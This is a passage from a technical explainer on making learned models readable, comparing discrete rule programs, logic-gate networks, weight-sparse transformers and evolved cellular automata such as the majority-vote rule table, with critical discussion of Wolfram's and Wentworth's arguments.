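| List letters by frequency | 75.7 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 1,334 | 894 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 1,297 | 1,086 |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 1,316 | 1,065 |

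On the third task, the rerun scored 32 points lower than the original experiment, and even the improved version did not reach the 2023 result. Friedman and colleagues had searched over the number of layers and heads for each task, so different settings may explain part of the gap. Even so, a training method whose results can vary this much is not yet reliable.

High accuracy on short inputs is also weak evidence of high accuracy on longer ones. When Friedman and colleagues used longer sequences and larger vocabularies, accuracy fell much faster for the programs than for ordinary transformers, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind. The adaptive version reversed strings with 99.99% accuracy when the length was 8 and there were 8 possible letters, but with only 59.35% accuracy when both numbers were 16.

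Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to optimisation error. For many of the tasks, a person can write an error-free program within the same restrictions, but training fails to find it. They add that heads which select a single token are less expressive than ordinary attention, so better training might not remove the whole gap.

### Reading a learned program

Friedman and colleagues examined a program of about 300 lines that sorts up to eight tokens with more than 99% accuracy. The program combines many clues rather than following a general sorting procedure. For instance, one head selects a 1 if the position to fill is near the start, and a 4 if it is further along. Finding a 1 makes the program more likely to output 1 in the first two positions, and finding a 4 makes it more likely to output 4 in the third to sixth. A hand-written solution needs two layers with one head, whereas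 the most accurate learned sorter had three layers with eight heads each.

A reader can follow every line of this program without finding a reason it should sort correctly. The program is also only partly discrete, because its last step gives each clue a real-valued weight and adds them up. The 300 lines do not include those weights.

The programs did well against small transformers on real text. In finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, the best program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for guessing the most common label for each word. But the program and the transformer both learned the task from about 14,000 sentences, without the earlier training on large amounts of general text that makes transformers strong. BERT, which had that training, scored above 92 on the full version of this test in 2018. The program's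 lead therefore shows that its restrictions do little harm when data are scarce, and they may also prevent some overfitting.

Lai-Dang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four text classification tasks. On film reviews, their programs were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 75.9% for an ordinary transformer. When classifying questions by answer type, the adaptive program cut the length from 5,520 to 827 and scored only 0.6 points lower than the 2023 method.

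Part of the improvement comes from making the programs less discrete. The adaptive version blends each head's matching table with real-valued scores, and a small neural network sets how much each contributes. On the task of listing letters by frequency, all of the gain in accuracy depended on reintroducing some continuous parameters. Accuracy was 80.8% with the blending and 75.0% without it, compared with 76.4% for the unimproved method. Better optimisation alone shortened the program from 1,334 to 920 but lowered accuracy to 73.6%.

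### Logic gates with a memory

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, called its state, so it doesn't need attention. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* describes a translation system whose state consists of bits, like those stored by flip-flops and latches in a computer chip. Learned gates update the bits after every token. One network reads the sentence into a fixed-size summary, and another writes the translation from that summary.

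The system scored 5.00 BLEU on translation between English and German during training, and 4.39 once its gates were discrete. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A standard recurrent network scored 5.41 in the same experiment. Rüttgers and colleagues say the system performs comparably to recurrent networks and transformers while using 20,000 times fewer logic operations, but they compared it with very weak versions of those models. The original transformer scored 28.4 on English to German in 2017, and translations that score around 5 are almost useless. The experiment shows that gradient descent can train gates with a memory, but it doesn't show that such gates can translate.

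### Converting a trained transformer into rules

Li and colleagues replaced trained transformers piece by piece. They first trained DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers, and BERT, which has 12, on 3,257 labelled tweets to identify which of four emotions a tweet expresses.

In the finished circuit, each token is in one of a limited number of states. A large input table gives the starting state for every token at every position, along with a short, fixed code that depends only on the token. In each layer, small tables turn a token's state into a short query code for each head, and its state and fixed code into short key codes. Because the codes are short, a table of a few hundred whole numbers can list the score for every pair of query and key. This table replaces the multiplication that was too large to tabulate.

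Each attention head here either selects a token or ignores it, whereas ordinary attention mixes information from all tokens in different proportions. Li and colleagues tried two ways of selecting. In order selection, the head keeps the token with the highest score and any others within a small margin of it. If the scores are 7, 6 and 2 and the margin is 1, it keeps the tokens that scored 7 and 6. In rule selection, the head uses no scores and instead applies a learned if-then rule to the codes and positions to determine whether to select a token.

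Further rules then move each token to a new state, depending on facts such as "head 8 selects a token in state 12" or "head 4 selects no token in state 7". After the last layer, each fact that holds for the final token (or, in BERT, for a special token at the start) adds a whole number of votes for or against each emotion. The emotion with the most votes is the answer.

The conversion starts with the last layer and works backwards. After each replacement, the remaining continuous layers train a little more to adapt to the rules above them. This order helps because the rules above a layer are already known, so the layer needs to produce only the distinctions that those rules use. Li and colleagues prove that the error rate of the whole circuit is at most the sum of the error rates of its parts. If each of DistilGPT2's six layers and the final vote failed 1% of the time, the circuit would be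 wrong at most 7% of the time. It was actually wrong on 33.5% of test tweets, so its parts must fail at least 4.8% of the time on average.

| Accuracy on 1,421 test tweets | DistilGPT2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Circuit with order selection | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| Circuit with rule selection | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Word counts | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The last row shows a word-count model, which gives each word piece a weight for each emotion and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. People can read such a model easily, so a circuit has to beat it to be worth the trouble. With order selection, the circuits beat it by 2.5 and 6.0 points but made about a third more mistakes than the original networks. With rule selection, where every step before the final vote is a rule, the DistilGPT2 circuit did clearly worse than the word-count model and the BERT circuit did about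 equally well, so deriving these circuits from a transformer brought no gain in accuracy.

In the partly converted networks with order selection, replacing the last one, two or three layers did not reduce accuracy, and DistilGPT2's accuracy rose slightly, to between 75.2% and 75.7%. Replacing each further layer lowered accuracy. Perhaps the later layers do little on this task that short rules cannot do, while the earlier ones, which first combine the words, need finer distinctions. Errors may also accumulate as more layers become discrete.

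Order selection preserves some of what the network learned beyond individual words. Li and colleagues ran the DistilGPT2 circuit on 2,000 tweets from other tasks, such as tweets collected to study topics besides emotion. With order selection, the circuit gave the same answer as the network on 62.1% of them, compared with 46.9% for the circuit with rule selection and 42.8% for word counts.

They also tried fitting the circuits only on training tweets that the original network classified correctly, so that the rules would not copy its mistakes. In single runs, this filter raised DistilGPT2's accuracy from 63.9% to 66.2% with order selection but lowered it from 57.5% to 55.2% with rule selection. Accuracy varied by about as much across three runs of the rule-selection circuit, so the filter may matter less than chance variation between runs.

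### One tweet, traced

Li and colleagues trace how the DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection handles the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", which ends with an emoji of a loudly crying face. The circuit correctly answers sadness, 1,909 votes ahead of joy. Of the 73 facts that hold for the final token, these three have the most influence:

| Fact about the last layer | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
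|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state A | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state B | +94 | −53 |
| Head 8 selects a token in state A | +82 | −58 |

The token in state A is the emoji. A rule in the previous layer put it there because all of these conditions held: heads 8 and 11 had selected "cry", head 10 had selected the emoji itself, some head had selected "exhausted", and head 4 had not selected any token in a certain other state. "Cry" shares its state with word pieces such as "miss" and "xiety" (from "anxiety"), and "exhausted" shares its code with "feel" and "miss". So the circuit counts the emoji as a sign of sadness partly because of the words near it. A model based on word counts can't do this, because it gives an emoji the same weight in every tweet.

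This explains one step, but it covers only part of the decision. The three facts account for 471 of the 1,909 votes by which sadness wins. The other 70 facts and the emotions' starting totals supply the rest. The trace also leaves out the earlier rules that put "cry" in its state. Readers have to guess what each state stands for from the words that end up in it, and a guess based on four words may not fit a fifth.

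The circuit takes up 47.9 megabits, less than a thirteenth of the original network. This size is a poor guide to reading time because 47.5 megabits are the input table, which lists about 50,000 word pieces at every position, for roughly three million entries. Someone who wants to understand one tweet only has to look up the word pieces in that tweet. The remaining tables and rules contain 240,439 conditions when written out as logic, and reading them once at one condition per second would take 67 hours. BERT's circuit is smaller, at 29.6 megabits, because BERT has a smaller vocabulary, but it has twice as many conditions.

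Rule selection roughly halves the number of conditions to read. For DistilGPT2, selection rules with 757 conditions replace score tables with 110,848, leaving 124,172 in total. But accuracy is 9 points lower, and the total is still thousands of times the limit of about 50 that *TT-Sparse* gives for human readers. A patient reader can investigate individual decisions in a circuit of this size, but nobody can read it all to learn in advance what it will do with new tweets.

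### Recovering programs from recurrent networks

Conversion works much better when the network has learned a simple algorithm. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers were already turning recurrent networks into finite-state machines in the 1990s. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each input.

Suppose a recurrent network learns to add two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. Between steps, it only has to remember whether to carry a 1. Its state may be a list of many real numbers, but if it has learned the task well, its states will form two tight clusters, one for each value of the carry. Replacing one cluster with 0 and the other with 1 turns the network into a table with eight rows, one for each combination of two input digits and a carry. The next carry is 1 when at least two of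 these three bits are 1, and the output digit is 1 when an odd number of them are.

*Opening the AI black box* (2024) automates this kind of analysis with a method called MIPS. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, looks for whole numbers that can replace its continuous states, and builds the table of transitions. It then searches for a short formula that matches the table and writes it as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. *Weights to Code* applies a similar idea to transformers. Its method first trains them with increasingly discrete choices, so that their variables do not overlap, and then searches for formulas. The paper reports results comparable to those for recurrent networks.

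In these cases, the code can replace the network without any loss because the task has a short, exact solution. MIPS finds a program when the network's continuous state encodes a discrete state. There is no short formula for classifying whether a tweet is sad, so the same search would not find a program for that task.

### Keeping weights continuous but few

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers use continuous weights rather than discrete parameters. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero, keeping most weights early in training and gradually fewer later. Gradient descent works as usual on the remaining weights.

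Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other signal held at its average value. These parts, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with equal loss. They were also necessary for the task, since performance fell severely when the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network.

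The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the network uses it. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no role in this task.

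Another circuit tracks whether a list in the code is inside another list. One signal marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that signal over all the text so far. A higher average means deeper nesting. From reading these continuous weights, Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. With two open brackets among 10 tokens the average is 0.2, but among 40 tokens it is 0.05, lower than for a single bracket among 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability, whose weights people could not read.

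Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day, even though Gao and colleagues had picked circuits that looked simple. The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description add 1,217 more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the same work, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

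### The price of sparse weights

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is mainly because current AI chips are fastest at multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fill such blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones, and that using them to build or fully explain the most capable systems is not feasible.

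In a sparse model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. The larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, so choosing where to put them resembles choosing the wiring in a logic network. But the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights still applies.

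One way to avoid the loss in fitting power is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator at each layer that converts signals between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. OpenAI lists this approach and more efficient training as the two ways forward.

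### Single weights and short rules

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested descriptions of single weights on ordinary text. Each description was a short Python rule that returned true or false at every position, and a language model wrote up to 100 candidates for each weight. To score a rule, the researchers deleted the weight wherever the rule returned false. The rule passed if the weight kept at least 75% of its effect, and if applying the weight only where the rule returned false restored at most 25%. A rule could return true for at most half of all positions.

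One weight in the sparse Python model passed with the rule "the token is *import* or *from*", which restored all of the weight's effect. A neuron that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights, with separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Most rules were this simple, and few depended on anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens.

On the text for which the language model had written the rules, 37% of weights in the best sparse model passed, compared with 12% to 13% in the ordinary models. These rates fell to 15% and at most 1.5% when the researchers required a rule to hold across ten new samples. So most apparent meanings of weights in the ordinary models were accidents of the sample. Pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but they were always higher for the sparse models.

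Even a rule that passes says only when a weight matters, whereas a table entry also states the output.

### Whether sparsity is enough

Sparse models are already partly discrete, because each connection either exists or doesn't. When 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, recording which ones are takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, more than the 4 bits that the MXFP4 format uses for a weight's value. Gao and colleagues' drawing of a circuit with nine connections is mostly a discrete wiring diagram, and the exact strengths matter less to a reader.

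They also tested how much the continuous values matter. In each circuit, they replaced every signal with one of two values, depending on which side of a threshold it fell. This often worked, though results varied a lot between models. One exception was the signal for nested lists, which has three meaningful levels: no list, a list, and a list within a list. Some attention signals grow steadily through a text so that recent tokens count for more. People can understand both kinds of signal as they are, so forcing them into two values would only make them less accurate.

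Sparser models had smaller circuits, but their signals were generally harder to reduce to two values. With fewer connections, each signal may have to carry more information in its exact size. The goals of using few weights and having on-or-off signals can therefore conflict.

For explaining a single behaviour, sparsity seems to give most of the benefit without discrete parameters. The quotation-mark circuit is easier to understand than the 300-line sorting program, and it comes from a model that can predict real code. But the program is complete, because its rules and final weights determine every output, whereas a sparse circuit approximates one part of a network on one task. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which any two signals with the same supposed meaning must be interchangeable. Someone who needs to know how a model usually closes a quotation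 mark can rely on such a circuit, but the rest of the network might still interfere on an unusual input.

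## Case studies of small models whose every rule is visible

One small rule determines everything a cellular automaton does. The automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and all the cells update at once. The same rule table gives every cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours' states. With two states and one neighbour on each side, the table has eight rows. For example, the table can give each cell the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, so a cell will be on if at least two of those three cells are on now.

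The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway created in 1970. It runs on a square grid where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. The full rule table has 512 rows, 140 of which produce a live cell. These rules produce blocks that never change, patterns that blink, and small shapes called gliders that travel across the grid.

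Several researchers have had computers learn such rules instead of writing them by hand. Their results show how much people gain from seeing every parameter of a learned model.

### A learned circuit in every cell

Neural cellular automata, an earlier design, give every cell the same small neural network instead of a table. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* describes one that draws a butterfly and regrows a damaged wing. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural network with a circuit of logic gates. They trained it through the same relaxation as other logic gate networks, so the finished rule is fully discrete.

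Their first test was the Game of Life. The training data contained all 512 neighbourhoods, and the finished circuit was right on every one, so it runs the game correctly on a grid of any size. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 are active, not counting those that only pass a signal on. People can state the same rule in a few sentences, and a circuit built by hand needs only 26 two-input gates, with standard adders to count the live neighbours and four more gates to check the count. The learned circuit is about 13 times as large. Training rewarded only correct answers, not smaller circuits. Some of the 336 gates may also have no connection to the output, since Miotti and colleagues report removing such gates only in their next experiment.

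In that experiment, the cells had to produce a checkerboard of 2 × 2 squares on a 16 × 16 grid. Each cell stored eight bits, one of which was its visible colour, and started with random values. Training compared the colours with the target only after 20 steps, so it didn't dictate the steps in between. The trained circuit had 22 active gates, and five remained after pruning. A full rule table would need a row for every combination of the 72 bits in a cell and its eight neighbours, or about 4.7 × 10²¹ rows.

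The five gates also work outside their training conditions. On a 64 × 64 grid, with four times as many steps, they still produce the checkerboard, which spreads from the bottom left to the top right. When the researchers switched off a large patch of cells, the rest of the pattern survived, and when they switched the patch back on, it repaired itself.

Less regular pictures took far more gates. A grid of coloured diagonal stripes used 465, and the outline of a lizard used 577. Miotti and colleagues suggest that the circuit's size adjusts to the complexity of the pattern, but three patterns are weak evidence for this, and the Game of Life circuit is large although its rule is short. The lizard circuit also shows that a discrete form can do little to help the reader. The picture has 20 × 20 black or white pixels, or 400 bits, while listing only the type of each of the 577 gates takes 2,308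 bits, so the circuit is harder to read than the picture. Miotti and colleagues add that training was numerically unstable and needed a lot of tuning, which makes it difficult to learn harder patterns.

### Evolving a table of 128 entries

A much older experiment used tables small enough to print on one line. In the 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield, Rajarshi Das and others at the Santa Fe Institute tried to evolve a cellular automaton that could find the majority state in a ring of 149 cells. If most cells start at 1, all should end at 1; otherwise, all should end at 0. A single threshold neuron connected to every cell could do this easily. But each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its three neighbours on either side, so information about the whole ring has to pass from cell to cell.

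A table for seven cells has 128 entries, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such tables. According to *Neutral Fitness Landscape in the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (2008), trying every table is feasible only for neighbourhoods of three or perhaps five cells. *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1996) describes a search that instead started with 100 random tables and tested each on 100 starting rows. It kept the best 20, then made 80 new ones by joining the first part of one good table to the last part of another and flipping a couple of entries. Each run repeated this for 100 generations.

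The most obvious rule table, in which each cell copies the majority of its seven-cell neighbourhood, fails completely. It creates solid blocks of 1s and 0s that never move, so the ring never reaches agreement. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, 1998) reports how often this rule table and the evolved ones were right on random starting rows, which are the hardest kind because close to half their cells are on. The last row of the results table comes from later work by other researchers, who selected the test cases along with the rules.

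| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majority, designed by hand | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evolved, nearly always gives the same answer | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Evolved, expands blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Evolved, sends signals | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Best later rule | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

Of 300 runs, 280 ended with a rule that expands blocks. The block-expanding rule in the table answers 1 unless the starting row contains a block of about eight 0s, which then spreads over the whole ring. This is a reasonable guess on 149 cells, but on 999 cells a block that long is likely to appear by chance whichever state has the majority. Only nine runs produced a rule that sends signals around the ring.

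### Explaining the table

The best of these nine rules, written in hexadecimal so that each character stands for four entries, is

0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F

This line is the complete model, and each entry has an exact meaning. The eighth entry, for example, is a 1, which means that a cell turns on if it is off, its three left neighbours are off and its three right neighbours are on. Yet a person could memorise all 128 entries without learning how the rule computes a majority. Mitchell and colleagues write that the computation is "almost always impossible to extract from the bits of the rule table". Crutchfield and colleagues compare the attempt to explaining how a pocket calculator finds a square root by describing the electrons in its circuits.

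The explanation came from running the rule and studying the patterns it made. Within a few steps, areas with many 1s become solid 1s, and areas with many 0s become solid 0s. Where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right, the boundary does not move. Where 0s on the left meet 1s on the right, a checkerboard of 1s and 0s appears and grows in both directions.

The checkerboard serves to compare the lengths of the blocks on either side of it. Suppose the ring has settled into one block of 85 ones and one of 64 zeros. The checkerboard's two edges each move one cell per step, one through the zeros and the other through the ones. After 64 steps, the first edge has crossed all the zeros and reaches the stationary boundary. The ones beyond that boundary then advance over the checkerboard at three cells per step, catch up with the other edge after another 64 steps, and fill the ring. If the block of zeros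 had been the larger one, the edge crossing the ones would have reached the boundary first, and the ring would have filled with zeros.

Crutchfield and colleagues call the moving boundaries particles, and list six kinds with their speeds and the results of their collisions. To test this explanation, they built a model from the particles alone, without the rule table. It predicted an accuracy of 77.5%, which matched the measured figure. For five earlier rules from the same run, its predictions were off by at most 5.6 percentage points.

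The particles also explain the errors. In another evolved rule, the boundary between the blocks moves too, and one edge of the growing region approaches it at half the speed of the other, so the larger block sometimes loses. This weakness isn't visible in any single entry of the rule's table. The rule was right 76.6% of the time on 149 cells but only 64.1% of the time on 999.

An entry's effect on accuracy can change even when the entry itself does not. The checkerboard first appeared in generation 8 of the best run, but it was not useful then, since flipping either or both of the two entries that sustain it left accuracy at 50%. By generation 17, other entries had changed, and suppressing the checkerboard cut accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. An entry always specifies what a cell does next, but its effect on the final answer depends on the rest of the table, much as the effect of a continuous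 weight depends on other weights.

### Sixteen entries that never fail

The evolved rules could not have reached 100%. Mark Land and Richard Belew also tried to evolve better ones. According to *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014), their difficulties made them wonder whether a perfect rule existed, and in 1995 they proved that no single table with two states and a limited neighbourhood can classify rings of every size correctly.

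Two tables can. In 1997, Henryk Fukś showed in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that two rules with eight entries each give the right answer every time. The first treats the 1s as cars on a circular road, and each car moves one place to the right if that place is free. The second is the majority rule for three cells. A ring of nine cells with four 1s and five 0s shows how they work together:

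| Step | Rule just applied | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 110100100 |
| 1 | traffic | 101010010 |
| 2 | traffic | 010101001 |
| 3 | traffic | 101010100 |
| 4 | traffic | 010101010 |
| 5 | majority | 001010100 |
| 6 | majority | 000101000 |
| 7 | majority | 000010000 |
| 8 | majority | 000000000 |

The traffic rule never changes the number of cars. If cars are in the minority, they spread out until no two are adjacent, and at least two empty places remain side by side. The majority rule then expands that gap until the ring is empty. If cars are in the majority, two of them end up side by side, and the same process fills the ring with cars.

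This solution needs something outside the ring to count the steps and switch rules halfway, which the evolved tables did not have. A related method avoids the switch by choosing between the two rules at random. It can be made as accurate as desired, but it becomes slower as the traffic rule's share increases. Fukś's pair has 16 entries instead of the evolved tables' 128, and a proof that it always works. On this task, the readable solution is therefore also the smaller and more accurate one, though it was designed by a person rather than evolved.

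### Wolfram's rule arrays

Stephen Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024) uses similar systems to argue that learned models will generally be hard to explain. It studies rule arrays, a kind of cellular automaton in which each cell can use a different rule at every step. The input is the top row of a grid, and each later row is computed from the one above it. Each position in the grid uses one of two rules, such as AND or XOR, and these choices are the model's only parameters. A rule array therefore resembles a logic gate network in which every gate takes its inputs from neighbouring cells.

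The training program picks one position at random, switches it to the other rule, and keeps the change unless the error rises. In one task, the position of a single black cell in the top row encoded a number x, and its position in the bottom row had to encode the value of a simple function with jumps. After 50,000 such mutations, the array came close to the right answer across the whole range of x. In another task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 30 steps. This took 1,705 mutations, of which the program kept 780.

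Always making the single most helpful change worked badly on the first task because the search soon got stuck. Random mutation also keeps changes that make no difference, some of which make later improvements possible.

Wolfram then compares learned arrays with engineered ones, using the function "a XOR (b OR c)" as one example. An engineer can rewrite it with AND and XOR alone, as a XOR b XOR c XOR (b AND c), and lay the operations out on the grid one after another. A reader with a diagram of the formula can follow each step. But this array is considerably larger than those that mutation finds, and larger still than the smallest possible ones. AND and XOR arrays seem to need at most 15 positions for any three-input function they can represent. The small arrays look random, and Wolfram sees no structure in them that would let a reader recognise the function.

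Wolfram's argument against requiring understandable models rests on computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running them step by step. Simple programs often behave this way. On this view, training searches through such behaviour until it finds some that happens to give the right results, like someone building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. Understanding a system in advance requires a shortcut, which an irreducible process does not have. Wolfram concludes that machine learning would lose most of its power if its models had to be understandable, and that its present successes would then be unlikely.

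### Testing the irreducibility argument

The experiments are too small to support so broad a conclusion. Wolfram infers irreducibility mainly from how complicated the arrays look and does not prove that any of them lacks a shortcut. The three-input functions certainly have one, because anyone can run the array on all eight possible inputs and write down the results, as *TT-Sparse* does with its trained units. The resulting table has only eight rows, however complicated the arrangement of rules. The table doubles in size with each added input, so this objection is weaker for arrays with more inputs.

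The training didn't reward readability either. The program kept every mutation that didn't increase the error, so positions with no effect on the result filled up with random choices. Wolfram's maps of partly trained arrays show regions where changing any single position leaves the error the same. A simplification step could therefore remove some of the disorder, as pruning did for the checkerboard circuit.

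The same problem can have readable and unreadable solutions, and the search method and its starting point also influence which one a program finds. On the task of making a pattern last a set number of steps, Wolfram reports that starting with an array that used one rule everywhere and choosing the most helpful change each time led to a solution he describes as "mechanical".

The five-gate checkerboard shows that training can find a readable rule when a very short one exists. Gradient descent found this rule without any reward for simplicity, and it works on grids that were not used in training. But a checkerboard is an unusually regular target, and the lizard needed 577 gates, so the example does not show that most tasks have a short rule.

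Learned solutions are sometimes larger than engineered ones, so a readable solution does not have to be longer. The learned Game of Life circuit is 13 times as large as the adder circuit, and the evolved voting table has eight times as many entries as Fukś's pair.

Wolfram grants that even irreducible systems contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where a simple description works, but he doubts that these will match what people want to know. They did match in the case of the voting rule. Its entries look random, but the particles explain its successes and mistakes and predict its accuracy.

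A weaker version of Wolfram's claim still holds. Training that rewards only accuracy usually produces disordered models, whether their parameters are discrete or continuous, although the disorder is visible when they are discrete.

### Labels

Discrete form may not be enough to make a model readable. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth argues that many symbolic models look easy to read because people read the names attached to the parts. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. If the five names are replaced with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but a reader can no longer tell that the diagram is about pavements. It could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. To understand it,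 a person would have to work out what each part corresponds to in the world, which is also the main problem in understanding neural networks. Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks here, because nobody mistakes their unlabelled units for something they understand.

Cellular automata have almost no labelling problem, so the difficulty of following their logic can be studied separately. An input to the voting table is the state of a cell, the output is its next state, and nothing outside the ring needs identifying. The table was still opaque, so missing labels are not the only obstacle. Many simple steps can also combine into behaviour that no single step reveals. The solution does support Wentworth in one respect, because Crutchfield and colleagues made progress by identifying new objects that do not appear in the table, the particles, and working out what each one indicates about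 the sizes of nearby blocks.

Several people replied to Wentworth that the number of unlabelled parts still matters, and the checkerboard circuit makes this hard to deny. A reader can work out the role of each gate in a circuit of five, but doing the same for 577 gates could take days and might not yield a short explanation.

Another reply, about structure, is that a Bayes net, a diagram of probabilities like the sprinkler example, produces its answers through a known procedure. Researchers who found a neural network running this procedure on a huge Bayes net would count that as great progress, even if the parts of the net had no names. Someone who uses a Bayes net from the start already knows this. Wentworth partly accepted the point, but answered that a neural network and a Bayes net are both circuits in which each part depends on only a few others, so the comparison should be between circuits.

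Another objection is that Wentworth compares models people designed with models a computer learned. On this view, symbolic models are readable because somebody chose the meaning of each part in advance, and a neural network designed the same way would be readable too. The voting experiments are good evidence for this. Fukś's rules and the evolved table have the same format, with two states on a ring, but only Fukś's rules, which were designed, are easy to explain.

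A large designed model can still be readable. One commenter cites the Unity game engine, Pixar's program for simulating light, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Each is too large for one person to know in full, but specialists can find and understand the part they need. Proponents hope software could learn to write such programs. Sceptics reply that the existing successes, such as a readable model of handwritten characters, are toy examples. A model of everything from the colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations might be a billion times more complicated, and nobody knows how software could give all its parts meaningful names.

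### The subject matter

Some people in this debate think the choice between rules and weights hardly matters for large models, which will be hard to understand at first either way because the world they describe is complicated. A system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent much of what people write about, including chess, cooking, grief and tax law. People who hold this view also cite small neural networks that researchers have fully explained, which suggests that continuous weights are not inherently impossible to understand.

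As a thought experiment, suppose a huge team of programmers wrote a chatbot by hand in ordinary, well-commented code. It would use a chess engine to play chess, an algebra package to do algebra, and routines that count syllables and check rhymes to write poems. Its list of facts would include a line placing penguins in Antarctica. If a programmer changed that line to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The program would cover the same subjects as a neural network, but a person could find and edit a fact in one place.

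Nobody has built such a program, and decades of attempts to write down general knowledge as rules have produced systems that do worse than learned models on most tests. The thought experiment shows that a model of a complicated subject need not be obscure in every part, but not whether any training method could find the orderly version.

The voting task, by contrast, has a very simple subject, finding the majority, yet evolution still produced a table that took a new kind of analysis to explain. So subject matter cannot be the only cause of opacity. The method used to search for the model also contributes, even when every parameter is a single bit.

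It is hard to decide how strongly a search should favour readable solutions. A mild preference for simple structure may leave a model almost as messy as before, while a strong one can badly weaken it or, as with weight-sparse transformers, make it require a lot of compute. A strong preference does little harm when the structure matches the problem. Making every cell share one rule is a severe restriction, but it rules out little that is useful for producing a checkerboard, because the pattern repeats. Sharing one rule also means that the rule does not depend on the size of the grid.

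### Millions of gates

The checkerboard circuit has made some people optimistic about logic gate networks in general. An explanation of a neural network, even a weight-sparse one, usually leaves part of the network unexplained, and that part could contain something important. The five-gate checkerboard circuit can be explained completely, and in principle so can a logic gate circuit of any size.

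The obvious objection is that useful networks have millions of gates, so any explanation has to describe larger units, as it does for neural networks. The voting rule suggests that this problem arises in much smaller models too, because its table has only 128 entries and its behavior still had to be explained in terms of larger units.

Defenders answer that an explanation needs both the meaning of the parts and the connections between them, and that gates help with the connections. Each gate has exactly two inputs, so software can trace every path that leads to an output and rule out all the others. In an ordinary neural network, nearly everything connects to nearly everything else, and deciding which connections to ignore takes judgement. Being able to trace the paths makes it easier for researchers to check a claim about a circuit, but not to come up with one.

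One proposal is to reward logic gate networks during training for reusing groups of gates. Large circuits designed by engineers are readable mostly because they reuse parts in this way. In the 26-gate circuit for the Game of Life, 20 of the gates are four copies of the same five-gate adder, so a reader who understands one copy understands most of the circuit. The training that produced the 336-gate circuit by gradient descent did not require any such repetition.

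## Experiments on what human readers gain

The people who call a circuit or a rule list readable are usually the researchers who built it. Several experiments have instead tested models on other people. Some asked participants which model they preferred, and others asked them to simulate a model by predicting its output for a given input. A few measured whether people made better decisions with a readable model or noticed when it was wrong. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

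### Tables, trees and lists

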